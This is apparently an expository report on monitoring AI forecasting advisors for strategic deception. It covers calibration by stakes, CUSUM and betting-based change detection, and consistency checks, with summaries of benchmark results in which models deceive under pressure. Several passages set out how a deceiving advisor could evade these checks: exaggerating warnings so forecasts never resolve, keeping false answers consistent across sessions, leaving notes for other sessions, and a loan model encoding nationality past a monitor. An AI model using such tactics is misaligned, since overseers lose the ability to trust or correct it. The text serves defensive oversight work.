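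To correct for this, the ministry should match important questions with routine ones of similar difficulty, as with the sets of linking questions. It should match them on subject, deadline, the amount of public information and the advisor's forecast, and choose the routine questions without looking at the outcomes. Some important questions will have no match, and the ministry should leave them out, though they may be the ones it most wants to test.

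Disasters are also rarer than routine events, which can make the advisor look better at high stakes. If an event happens 2% of the time, a forecaster that always answers 2% gets a Brier score of 0.02, which looks much better than the 0.178 for routine questions. The ministry should compare forecasts that give the same probability, not raw scores. Even then, it takes around 80 resolved forecasts of 1% to show that such events really happen 5% of the time, and the disaster would have to occur in about four of those cases.

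Distant deadlines make important questions harder and can also distort the advisor's track record. A question about whether a bank will fail within five years can resolve early only if the bank fails. Suppose the advisor gave each of 100 banks a 20% chance of failing, and eight have failed after two years. If the ministry scored only those eight forecasts, the only ones resolved so far, it would conclude that events given a 20% chance always happen. It should wait for the deadline before scoring any of the forecasts, and compare only questions with equally distant deadlines.

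An advisor may also word its answers more cautiously when it recognises that a question is serious. If it says "there is a real possibility" and an official records that as 40%, the error may be the official's, so the ministry should ask for a number in the same format every time. Caution in the numbers is easier to recognise because it moves them toward 50%. Events given 65% then happen perhaps 80% of the time, which makes d positive instead of negative.

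### Comparing the advisor with independent forecasters

Matching questions accounts only for the kinds of difficulty that the ministry thinks of. The ministry can account for other kinds by giving the same questions to independent forecasters, such as another company's AI system or a panel of experts. If high-stakes questions are just harder, the other forecasters should do worse on them too.

Suppose the comparison group's Brier score rises from 0.180 on routine questions to 0.230 on important ones, while the advisor's rises from 0.178 to 0.250. The advisor got worse by 0.072 and the group by 0.050, so difficulty probably explains about two thirds of the advisor's decline, leaving 0.022 to be explained. The ministry should subtract the group's score from the advisor's on each question before averaging, because a surprising event hurts everyone's score and subtracting removes much of that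 shared noise.

The ministry can begin this comparison before any question resolves. If honest disagreements between the advisor and the panel have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the advisor's answers also lean 15 points toward the decision it favours, about seven questions are enough to detect the lean, compared with 50 resolved forecasts in the earlier test. The ministry must measure this lean against the advisor's usual disagreement with the panel on routine questions. A lean doesn't prove the advisor wrong, because it may be better informed than the panel, and the ministry can tell which was right only from the outcomes.

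The other forecasters must answer without seeing the advisor's forecast, or they may move toward it. They also need the same confidential information, which can be hard to share when the question concerns a plan to withdraw a bank's guarantee. AI systems trained on similar text may share errors or biases, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends also comparing a forecasting system with simpler ones, such as a conventional statistical model or a language model working without tools. A statistical model has no motive to influence the decision, though it may be less accurate than the advisor.

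### Forecasts that never resolve

Many high-stakes forecasts can't be scored fairly because people act on them. If the advisor estimates that a bank has a 60% chance of failing without its state guarantee, the ministry will probably keep the guarantee, and nobody will learn whether the bank would have failed without it. If the estimate is 5%, the ministry withdraws the guarantee and learns whether the bank fails.

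The advisor's answer therefore affects whether anyone can check it. If the advisor falsely reassures the ministry and the policy fails, the record shows a bad forecast. But when a false warning persuades the ministry not to act, the forecast can't be scored, so an advisor trying to block reforms could exaggerate their dangers for years without damaging its record.

Warnings can also look wrong because people heeded them. Suppose the advisor gives each of 60 banks an 80% chance of running short of cash, and these forecasts are accurate if nobody intervenes. The ministry lends money to some of the banks and prevents about a fifth of the shortages, so only about 65% of the banks run short. The ministry was treating this same gap between forecasts and outcomes as a sign of deception. It would be most likely to lend when the stakes were high, so its own lending would produce the gap in the cases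 where it was looking for deception.

Asking two conditional questions avoids this error. The advisor forecasts what will happen if the ministry lends the money and what will happen if it does not. The ministry can score only the forecast for the option it chooses. To learn about both options, it could use a lottery when its officials have no clear preference, or introduce a reform in randomly chosen regions first. Few governments would decide by lottery whether to lend to a large bank, so randomizing works best for decisions of moderate importance.

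Outcomes also accumulate slowly. A ministry that makes ten important decisions a year and gets a usable outcome from six of them will need more than eight years to collect 50. By then the supplier will have replaced the model several times, so the record will mix results from different advisors.

### Experiments on stakes and honesty

Researchers can avoid the wait by changing the stakes themselves in situations where they already know the honest answer. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) tested seven recent models on 60 software tasks, in Chinese and English, with requirements that nobody could meet. Each task had a neutral version, one that promised a reward for success, and one that threatened bad consequences for failure. A response counted as deceptive if the model recognised the problem in the reasoning it wrote before answering but still presented the task as achievable.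 The table shows the percentage of deceptive responses.

| Model | Neutral | Reward | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 35.8 | 45.8 | 60.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.5 | 49.2 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 93.3 | 95.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.8 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| All seven | 49.9 | 55.6 | 68.5 |

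In the neutral versions, GPT-5.5 gave three deceptive responses out of 120 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave four. Under pressure, GPT-5.5 gave 66 and Claude gave two, a difference that testing only the neutral versions would have missed. In one task, a user demanded proof that a system had no defects after three days of tests. GPT-5.5 explained in the neutral version that tests could not prove this. Under pressure, it redefined "zero-defect" to mean that no serious known defects remained open, and reported that the system met the standard.

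Pressure had no significant effect when users openly asked for help deceiving someone else. The models helped in 64.3% of neutral cases and 65.2% of cases under pressure. Kimi-K2.6 classified all the responses, including its own, and agreed with human judges on 46 of 50 responses to the impossible tasks. The experiment also represents strategic divergence imperfectly, because a model that gave in to the user's pressure may only have been sycophantic.

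*Think Before You Lie* uses a dataset called DoubleBind to test whether models stay honest as honesty becomes more expensive. In one dilemma, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the person praised a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model chooses between speaking up and staying silent, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each option. When models had to answer immediately, the honest option was the more probable one about 80% of the time, but its probability tended to fall as the cost rose. The Gemma models, a family of open models from Google, became more likely to recommend deception at higher costs.

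The researchers also reworded the dilemmas and ran the models again. Dishonest answers often became honest, while honest ones rarely changed. If an advisor's lies about important questions changed as easily, asking several times might expose them, and averaging the answers would reduce the distortion from lying as well as the random error. But the models were recommending what someone else should do, which may differ from what they would do themselves. Most were also fairly small open models, and an advisor with a fixed goal might lie more consistently.

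Deception does not always increase with the stakes. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of cases from several deception tests and compared the ratings with how Llama 3.3 70B behaved. In two sets of tests, one of which measured whether the model deliberately underperformed, deception increased with the stakes. In two others, including the MASK benchmark, there was no clear relationship. In a test where the model could hide possible rule-breaking from an auditor, deception decreased as the stakes rose, which suggests the model was more likely to report serious violations than minor ones. McKenzie and colleagues consider these results very unclear. In MASK, for example, GPT-4o may have rated a case as high-stakes because someone in it was pressing the model to lie.

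Deception may also rise and then fall as the stakes increase. In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models work through 14 linked consulting tasks for a language-model supervisor, while disruptive events put them under low, medium, high or critical pressure. These events ranged, for example, from losing part of a survey to losing all the research. A separate model then reviewed the whole project for deception. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o, the two models tested at each level, both deceived more as pressure rose from low to high. But GPT-4o deceived less at the critical level, where it tended to respond with a statement about being honest and reliable. A ministry that compared only its most routine and gravest questions could miss a problem in between, so it should divide the stakes into several levels if it has enough forecasts.

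An advisor's honesty under pressure can change after further training, even on an unrelated subject. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9 for honesty on one part of MASK after training on correct mathematics, but 34.3 after training on incorrect mathematics. The honesty score of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell by 25% when flawed medical answers made up 1% of an otherwise ordinary training set. A ministry would need to repeat its comparison after every update, because a result from the old version may not hold for the new one.

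## Raising an alarm when an advisor's performance shifts

The ministry can score a finished record by stakes to learn how its advisor has behaved so far. It also needs to know soon if that behaviour changes, because a supplier can replace the model overnight, and an advisor may start misleading people only once they rely on it. Statistical methods for change detection track a stream of results and raise an alarm when the process producing them has changed. Engineers already use these methods to monitor factories, power networks and internet traffic.

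If the ministry repeats its calibration test whenever a forecast resolves and acts on the first significant result, it will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing is wrong. A 5% chance of a false alarm applies only to a single look at the data. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. Companies that monitor language models do much the same. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, reran a standard test at the 5% level after every new observation, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

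### CUSUM, one forecast at a time

A sensitive alarm catches a change quickly but also raises more false alarms. Two numbers describe this trade-off. The average run length is the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. The ministry wants a long average run length and a short delay.

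The classic method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, present it as a running comparison between two descriptions of the data, f₀ for behaviour before the change and f₁ for behaviour after it. After each observation x, the user updates a running score S:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log[f₁(x_t) / f₀(x_t)])

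The logarithm is positive if the observation is more likely after the change than before it, and negative if it is less likely. The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold h.

Suppose the ministry tracks events its advisor gives an 80% chance and wants to know if the share that happen falls to 60%. When an event happens, the ratio is 0.60/0.80 and S falls by 0.29. When it does not, the ratio is 0.40/0.20 and S rises by 0.69. The table shows ten forecasts.

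| Forecast | Did the event happen? | Change in S | New value of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | −0.29 | 0 |
| 2 | No | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Yes | −0.29 | 0.41 |
| 4 | Yes | −0.29 | 0.12 |
| 5 | Yes | −0.29 | 0 |
| 6 | No | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| 7 | No | +0.69 | 1.39 |
| 8 | Yes | −0.29 | 1.10 |
| 9 | No | +0.69 | 1.79 |
| 10 | No | +0.69 | 2.48 |

S never goes below zero. Without this floor, 500 good forecasts would take the sum to about −46, and it would take around 440 bad ones to bring it back to zero, so a long honest record would delay the alarm for an advisor that had turned dishonest.

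The threshold h controls how often false alarms occur. As long as 80% of the events happen, the ratio f₁/f₀ averages exactly 1, because 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1. So each time S leaves zero, its chance of reaching h before it falls back to zero is at most 1 in e^h. Reaching h therefore takes at least e^h attempts on average, and each attempt uses at least one forecast. Setting h = log γ keeps the average run length at γ or more. For an average run length of 1,000, h is 6.9, and ten failed forecasts in a row would push S above it.

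This guarantee is conservative. Wang and Xie also give a closer approximation, which puts the average run length in this example at around 16,000. The ministry could use simulations to find a lower threshold, a little above 4, that still allows about 1,000 forecasts between false alarms and would roughly halve the delay.

### How long a shift goes unnoticed

After the change, S rises by a steady amount per forecast on average, so the delay is roughly the threshold divided by that amount:

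delay ≈ log γ / D(f₁‖f₀)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average value of log[f₁/f₀] when the data come from f₁. It measures how much evidence of the change a typical observation adds. It is zero if the two behaviours are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For a fall from 80% to 60%,

D = 0.60 × log(0.60/0.80) + 0.40 × log(0.40/0.20) ≈ 0.105

and the delay with γ = 1,000 is 6.9 / 0.105, or about 66 resolved forecasts.

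| Share of 80% forecasts that come true after the change | Divergence | Delay if γ = 1,000 | Delay if γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0.0012 | 5,700 | 3,800 |
| 75% | 0.0074 | 940 | 620 |
| 70% | 0.028 | 245 | 163 |
| 65% | 0.061 | 113 | 76 |
| 60% | 0.105 | 66 | 44 |
| 50% | 0.223 | 31 | 21 |

Small shifts take far longer to detect, because the divergence shrinks roughly in proportion to the square of the gap. Wang and Xie cite a theorem showing that, as γ grows, no procedure with the same average run length can have a noticeably shorter delay than the formula gives.

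Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay only a little, because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ. A ministry that receives ten important forecasts a year could reasonably choose γ = 100, which means only one false alarm a decade, but this shortens the delay by just a third.

### When neither behaviour is known in advance

CUSUM works this well only if the user can specify both f₀ and f₁. The chart above climbs on average only when fewer than about 71% of the events happen. If the share fell from 80% to 75%, S would tend to drop back to zero, and the alarm would sound only when enough bad outcomes clustered by chance. This would take about 1,100 forecasts on average, compared with the 940 in the table for a chart designed for that change. Misjudging the advisor's normal behaviour can cause false alarms. If an honest advisor had always been a little overconfident, so that only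 70% of its 80% forecasts came true, the chart would raise a false alarm every few hundred forecasts.

A ministry can't know in advance how large its advisor's lies will be. Wang and Xie describe several remedies. One is to run many charts side by side, each designed for a different change. Another is to estimate the new behaviour from recent data while the chart is running. A third is to search through every possible change after each observation, which usually takes more computation as the record grows. Most of these assume that the user knows the normal behaviour precisely.

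Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, remove that assumption with a method based on betting. Imagine that before each forecast resolves, a new gambler arrives with one dollar. All the gamblers then bet everything they have that the advisor's 80% is too high. Each dollar becomes 75 cents if the event happens and two dollars if it does not. These multipliers are the two likelihood ratios from the CUSUM example, and the bet is fair if 80% is the right probability. If L is the latest multiplier, the gamblers' total money follows

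M_n = L_n × (M_{n−1} + 1)

and the ministry raises the alarm when M reaches γ dollars.

This controls false alarms because, if nothing has changed, the gamblers gain nothing on average. After n forecasts they should together have, on average, no more than the n dollars they brought. When the alarm sounds they have at least 1,000 dollars, so on average at least 1,000 forecasts must have resolved by then. The only condition is that the bets never favour the gamblers while the advisor behaves normally, so the observations need not be independent or follow the same distribution.

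The ministry can therefore define normal behaviour loosely. If it regards any share of 77% or more as normal, it can offer bets that are fair at 77%, which multiply a dollar by 0.78 if the event happens and by 1.74 if it does not. The gamblers lose money on average at every higher share. With this looser definition, detecting a fall to 60% takes about 96 forecasts instead of 66.

The ministry also doesn't have to specify the new share exactly. It can split each dollar equally among bets designed for shares of 50%, 60%, 70% and 75%, and Shin and colleagues show that this mixture keeps the same guarantee. If the share falls to 60%, the bet designed for it starts with a quarter of the money, so it must grow 4,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold, which takes about 79 forecasts. Shin and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected delay, which adds an allowance for the randomness of the outcomes.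 With a single bet designed for 60%, the expected delay is at most 88 forecasts.

Shin and colleagues tried the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, using the margin by which the team won or lost each game. They defined normal play as an average margin of −1 or worse, looked for an average above +1, and assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points. They set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, more than ten seasons. The alarm sounded during the 2014–15 season, the first after the star player LeBron James returned to the team.

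### Testing calibration as outcomes arrive

An advisor's forecasts are not all 80%, but the bets can adapt to any probability. For a forecast p and an outcome y, coded 1 or 0, the multiplier

1 + λ(p − y)

averages 1 whenever p is the right probability. The number λ sets the size of the bet and must be chosen before the outcome is known. With p = 0.8 and λ = 1.25, this gives the 75 cents and two dollars again. A positive λ bets that forecasts are too high and a negative one that they are too low. If the ministry has recorded which direction would favour the decision it thinks the advisor wants, it can choose the sign of λ for each question accordingly.

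*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses bets to test whether a forecaster is calibrated at all. A single gambler starts with one dollar and reinvests everything. If the forecasts are calibrated, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. This is a stricter guarantee than an average run length, which allows a false alarm to occur eventually. But the gambler may lose most of the dollar during a long honest period and take a long time to recover after a change, much like a CUSUM without its floor. A sequential calibration test therefore suits a new advisor better than one with a long good record.

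The method also works for forecasts that give probabilities for the possible values of a quantity, such as inflation. If these forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. The gambler bets that the outcomes will not be spread this evenly. Arnold and colleagues point out that a test at the end of the year can miss errors that cancel out. If a weather forecaster's predictions are too high for six months and too low for the next six, they may look well calibrated over the year, but a gambler who bets month by month can profit from both halves.

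Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied these tests to inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Simple models generally stayed calibrated, but some more complex Bayesian models that forecast several economic series together were overconfident. Their failures clustered in certain periods, including the global financial crisis in the United States and the post-pandemic surge in inflation in the euro area. These statistical models had no motive to mislead, so an alarm during a crisis may only mean that economic conditions have changed.

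### Measuring against another forecaster

As in the comparison by stakes, a reference forecaster who answers the same questions can help distinguish a crisis from a change in the advisor. The ministry can monitor the difference between the advisor's Brier scores and the reference forecaster's.

Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, developed a way to track such differences without assuming anything about how the outcomes arise. Their method gives a confidence interval for the average difference so far, which remains valid however often someone checks it. They compared forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. From about the 10,000th game onward, the interval showed that the betting odds had been more accurate on average.

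However, an average over the whole record is a poor way to catch a switch. Suppose the advisor beats the reference by 0.01 on each of 900 questions and then does worse by 0.04 on each of the next 200. Its average is still slightly better than the reference's, so a test of the average would not raise an alarm. Choe and Ramdas contrast their test with an earlier one by Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel of whether one forecaster is at least as good as the other at every point in time. They consider that claim too strong for two unrelated forecasters, since rejecting it shows only that the other was better at some point. But the ministry is looking for a temporary decline. An e-detector can also monitor the score differences directly, treating them like the Cavaliers' margins, and a long good period before the decline doesn't keep it from detecting the change.

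### Sorting by time or by stakes

An advisor that lies only on important questions may cause little change in the overall stream. If a tenth of the 80% forecasts are high-stakes and only 60% of those come true, the share of all the forecasts that come true falls only to 78%. By the table above, that drop takes about 5,700 forecasts to detect. A chart for the high-stakes forecasts alone would need 66 of them, or about 660 forecasts overall. A second chart for the low-stakes forecasts need not add to the false alarms, because each chart counts only its own forecasts. With γ = 1,000 for both, the two together still average no more than one false alarm per 1,000 forecasts.

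Li saw the same effect when monitoring the quality of a language model's answers. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a slight drop in quality in a single topic, no matter how many answers an expensive grader checked, but a monitor with a separate bet for each topic did. *Bet on Features* (2026) develops a related audit in which the bets against a forecaster can depend on features of each case. The ministry could use stakes as one of these features and place larger bets on the more important questions.

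Separate charts in time order can catch an advisor that changed after an update. They may miss one that has always misled people on high-stakes questions if the ministry estimates the advisor's normal behaviour from the same record. To catch such an advisor, the ministry can sort its resolved forecasts from lowest to highest stakes and run CUSUM along the list. A steep climb in S marks a level of stakes above which the advisor does worse. Average run length means little for a list of fixed length, so the ministry should shuffle the list many times and count how often S climbs as high by chance. Neither method helps against an advisor that lies only once, on a decisive question.

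### The wait for questions to resolve

These delays are all measured in resolved forecasts, so the ministry also has to wait for the outcomes. Suppose it receives twenty forecasts of 80% a month, each about an event six months away. If the advisor changes today, the first affected outcome arrives in six months and the 66th more than three months after that. By the time of the alarm, the ministry will have received about 185 forecasts from the changed advisor. The wait is much longer for important questions, because at six usable outcomes a year it takes eleven years to collect 66.

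Questions with different deadlines also resolve out of order, so results for forecasts made before and after an update arrive mixed, which makes the change look smaller. The ministry can reduce this problem by keeping a separate chart for each forecast horizon.

Long-range forecasts also overlap. If the ministry asks every month about inflation a year ahead, twelve forecasts are open at any time, and a single shock can make all of them wrong. Grob and colleagues use a correction from Arnold and colleagues that divides the forecasts into twelve series, one for each calendar month. They track the highest sum the gambler in each series has reached, average the twelve, and multiply the threshold by e × log 12, or about 6.8. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the average must therefore reach about 135 dollars instead of 20.

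### Monitoring contradictions

The ministry can monitor consistency violations on the day the advisor answers, without waiting for outcomes. Each time it asks an important question, it can also ask linked low-stakes questions and record whether the answers break a consistency rule. It should count only one result per important question, because sets of questions built around the same answer overlap.

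With an average run length of 1,000, the delay formula gives the following numbers of important questions.

| Usual violation rate | Rate after the change | Important questions before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 75% | 81 |
| 5% | 25% | 31 |
| 5% | 95% | about 3 |

A ministry that asks ten important questions a year would still need about three years to ask 31, but this is much better than eleven years. If the lies are large enough to cause a contradiction almost every time, three contradictions in a row set off the alarm. At the usual rate of 5%, the chance that three particular questions in a row all produce contradictions is only 1 in 8,000.

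The ministry can account for the size of each violation by feeding the arbitrage metric into an e-detector for bounded data. It must first cap the metric so that one extreme contradiction can't set off the alarm alone.

A calibration chart has a built-in standard, but a chart of contradictions has to be judged against the advisor's usual rate of contradiction, which a routine update can change. A second chart, tracking the matched low-stakes question sets, can serve as a control. If both charts raise an alarm, the update has probably changed how coherent the advisor is in general. If only the high-stakes chart does, strategic divergence becomes a more likely explanation.

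### Results with language models

Li used a similar control to check language models that grade other models' answers. Companies often use such graders, and when the grades fall, either model could have changed. Li regularly gave the grader a fixed set of answers that people had already graded. Because these answers stay the same, a shift in their grades must come from a change in the grader. After a real update from one version of Google's Gemini to another, the method correctly identified the grader as the source of the change in all 60 runs. A variant of CUSUM kept false alarms within its limit but detected a real shift toward lenient grading only 8% of the time. The ministry needs the same precaution if a language model writes its linking questions or decides how ambiguous forecasts resolved.

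Other trials have had mixed results. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses CUSUM within a single answer to detect when a model starts making things up. In the cases it caught, a version that learns its likelihood ratios from data raised the alarm after 11 to 13 tokens (fragments of words), compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate. A signal that arrives with every token provides far more information than a few resolved forecasts a month.

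*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested methods for detecting when models get worse during long conversations. In conversations with a planned decline, CUSUM raised an alarm in 6 of 18 with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule raised one in 11 and 16, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without a decline. In an earlier part of the study, the models got worse from the first turn, so the detectors had no period of normal performance to use as a baseline. A ministry would have the same problem if it estimated its advisor's normal violation rate from important questions on which the advisor was already lying.

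*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that change detection should become a central tool for monitoring deployed models. It lists possible responses to an alarm, including recalibrating or auditing the system, having people review its answers, suspending one of its features, and switching to a fallback. Measures of reliability from before the alarm may no longer hold, and the operator may have to rebuild them. CUSUM also gives an estimate of when the shift began, which is the last time S was at zero. The ministry can compare that date with the supplier's updates, with any crisis that also surprised other forecasters, and with when its own officials began to act on the advisor's answers.

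## How a coherent false account passes consistency checks, and what it costs

A consistency check can catch a lie only if the lie leads to contradictory answers. An advisor can avoid contradictions, however many questions it is asked, by changing its other answers to fit the false one. De Finetti's theorem implies that this is always possible, because answers based on any probability distribution are coherent, even if the distribution is invented.

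Fluri and colleagues still hope to catch lies because true answers should be easier to keep consistent. How useful the checks are against a careful liar therefore depends on how many extra false answers it must give to stay consistent, and on how likely someone is to score those answers.

### One lie becomes six

The electricity authority's advisor reports a 0.10 chance of serious failure (Q) instead of the 0.60 it believes, to stay below the authority's limit of 0.20. Suppose it tries to make its answers fit by changing only its forecast of a component recall. It honestly puts the chance of failure at 0.90 with a recall and 0.30 without one. If it gives the recall a probability of a, the expected-evidence rule requires

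P(Q) = 0.90 × a + 0.30 × (1 − a) = 0.30 + 0.60 × a

Even if the advisor says the recall is impossible, it can't coherently report less than 0.30, and the authority won't install the system. The advisor must therefore falsify the conditional answers too.

Changing only one of them hardly helps. If the advisor keeps the probability of a recall at 0.50 and the probability of failure after a recall at 0.90, P(Q) is at least 0.45. If it instead keeps the 0.50 and the 0.30 probability of failure without a recall, P(Q) can be as low as 0.15, which is low enough to get the system installed. But the advisor would then have to claim that a recall makes failure much less likely, and any engineer would ask why.

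The table shows one coherent set of answers that includes the false 0.10. The last column gives the squared difference between each false answer and the belief, which is how much that answer worsens the expected Brier score if the question resolves.

| Question | Belief | Answer that fits the lie | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failure | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| No serious failure | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
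| Recall | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Recall and failure | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.14 |
| Recall or failure, or both | 0.65 | 0.525 | 0.02 |
| Failure if there is a recall | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Failure if there is none | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

These answers break none of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues use, but six of the seven are false.

### Opposite pressures from consistency and scoring

The extra false answers are also forecasts, so people can score them if the questions resolve. This gives the authority a reply to the objection that a coherent account can still be false. An honest answer to a linked question contradicts the advisor's report on Q, which the authority can see the same day, while a false answer avoids the contradiction but will tend to score worse than an honest one would have.

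A compromise between the honest answer and the one that matches an earlier false report is still both inconsistent and inaccurate. Suppose the advisor has falsely reported a 0.10 probability of failure and must then give the probability of no failure. The honest answer, 0.40, doesn't reduce accuracy but produces a violation of 0.34 on the arbitrage metric. The false answer, 0.90, produces no violation but worsens the expected Brier score by 0.25. An answer of 0.65, halfway between them, produces a violation of 0.10, ten times the usual threshold, and worsens the expected score by 0.06.

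With linked questions, an advisor's record on small questions can also be evidence about its motive. A divergent advisor must either contradict itself or answer some small questions differently from an honest one, so the likelihood ratio is no longer 1.

The authority should score the linked answers as a separate group. The finance ministry, which makes about ten important decisions a year, could ask three linked questions about each decision, all resolving within the year. Suppose that to support its lies, the advisor must answer 80% on each linked question when its honest estimate is 65%. The ministry needs about 50 independent outcomes to detect that gap. If errors about the same decision have a correlation of 0.5, its 30 linked answers a year count as about 15 independent ones, so it would need a little over three years. Waiting for the important forecasts themselves to resolve would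 take more than eight years.

### False answers that nobody can score in time

Consistency checks constrain the advisor much less for the grid, because the questions that limit its report on Q all mention the failure. The advisor can therefore answer thousands of ordinary questions honestly and give false answers only to those about the failure.

These false answers also depend heavily on a single outcome. The advisor thinks there is a 40% chance that the system won't fail. If it doesn't, most of the false answers will score better than honest ones would have. If it does, several will look bad at once, but they count as only one surprise because they share the same cause.

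The authority also learns the outcome too late, after installing the system, when the advisor has little use for its reputation. Installing the system in stages would help. Suppose one region gets it three months before the others, and Q counts a serious failure anywhere. A failure in that region during those months is a case of Q, so its probability can't be higher than Q's. If the advisor honestly gives it 0.25, it can't consistently report 0.10 for Q. If it instead gives 0.05, the authority can compare that answer with the outcome before committing the rest of the country. One outcome is weak evidence, but repeating this in several regions would start to build a record.

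Some of the false answers may never resolve, because a conditional question is void if its condition doesn't occur. Paleka and colleagues give such questions a third possible result, "none", besides yes and no. The false answer with the largest penalty in the table, the 0.15 for failure after a recall, counts only if there is a recall, which has a 50% chance. Testers can choose conditions that are likely to occur. They can do less about an advisor's false warnings meant to block the system, since a successful one leaves every question about the system's first year unanswered.

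Finally, a small lie may need no supporting lies. If it stays within the range allowed by the advisor's honest answers to linked questions, or within the advisor's ordinary error, the advisor loses no accuracy on its other answers.

### Keeping one story across separate sessions

We have assumed so far that the advisor knows which questions are linked. In practice, the authority asks them in separate sessions and disguises some as coursework or routine planning. To keep its false account consistent, the advisor has to recognise that each question bears on the decision and then give a number that fits its answers in sessions it cannot see.

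The table shows how likely the advisor is to recognise every linked question if it recognises each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of recognising one question | All of 3 | All of 5 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 17% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

The first row uses the detection rate of the best language model in McKenzie and colleagues' comparison. An advisor no better than this would almost certainly give itself away over ten questions. But questions about the same control system share much of their vocabulary, so an advisor that recognises one will probably recognise most of the others, and its true chances of avoiding detection are higher than those in the table. It could also treat every question about electricity as linked to the decision, but then it would give false answers to unrelated questions and damage its record.

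Models can often tell that a test is artificial, as Smith and colleagues found with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But neither this result nor McKenzie and colleagues' figure measures how well a model notices that an ordinary-looking question is logically connected to someone else's decision, which the grid advisor needs to do. Both results are from 2025, and newer models are presumably better at it.

Recognition alone is not enough, because the false numbers must also agree. OpenAI's o1 often kept its lies consistent in Vaugrante and colleagues' test, but the follow-up question came in the same conversation, where the model could see what it had said. Without shared memory, one session might give a 10% chance of failure and another 18%. Either figure would get the system installed, but the two would contradict each other.

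Copies of the same model may nevertheless agree because they had the same training. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model summarised loan applications and a second copy read the summaries and made the decisions. The training data rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which avoided the penalty and still gave the second copy the information it needed. Smith and colleagues suspect this was a learned reflex rather than a plan, but a reflex would be enough to keep separate sessions consistent. However, the loan model had an easier task than the grid advisor because one copy's text went directly to the other.

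An advisor that can use tools might also leave a note in a file or on a web page that a supposedly separate session can read. The authority would therefore have to close those channels as well as turn off the advisor's memory.

### The "look consistent game"

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more general version of this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Another part of the system, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is really happening. People can train the reporter only on situations they understand. An honest reporter does well in this training, but so does a "human simulator", which answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when something happens that people can't see, such as tampering with the camera.

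A human simulator already has a false account to give, which is the world as people picture it. Christiano and colleagues propose looking for inconsistencies between its answers about different situations. Suppose the system tampers with the camera in two nearly identical situations, but the tampering is visible in only one. A human simulator will report tampering only in that one, and people may wonder why such a small difference changed the answer.

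They also describe a subtler trace. Suppose the system normally has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond only looks safe. One harmless-looking feature of its plan, such as repeatedly reading the same part of a computer's memory, is a step towards tampering and raises the chance of tampering to 49%. People can see this feature but don't know what it does. When it is present, the diamond looks safe about half the time, and an honest reporter attributes nearly all these cases to tampering.

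A human simulator treats the two explanations as equally likely, so it reports tampering in about 25% of all cases with this feature and a safe diamond in another 25%, but both together in only 0.5%. If the two events were unrelated, as people would expect, both would happen in about 6% of cases. Someone who compared many answers could notice that the events rarely occur together. No single set of answers breaks a law of probability, but the pattern is suspicious because it looks like the result of reasoning from the wrong picture of the world.

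Christiano and colleagues then argue against their own proposal. Once training penalises inconsistency, a bad reporter switches from simply imitating people's beliefs to giving whatever answers will pass the checks people can apply, which they call the "look consistent game". They suspect that some cheating strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone could establish the truth. To choose between consistent stories, people usually also need something else, such as a preference for simple explanations that have worked before. For one family of checks, including the one about strange correlations, they sketch a cheating strategy that might succeed.

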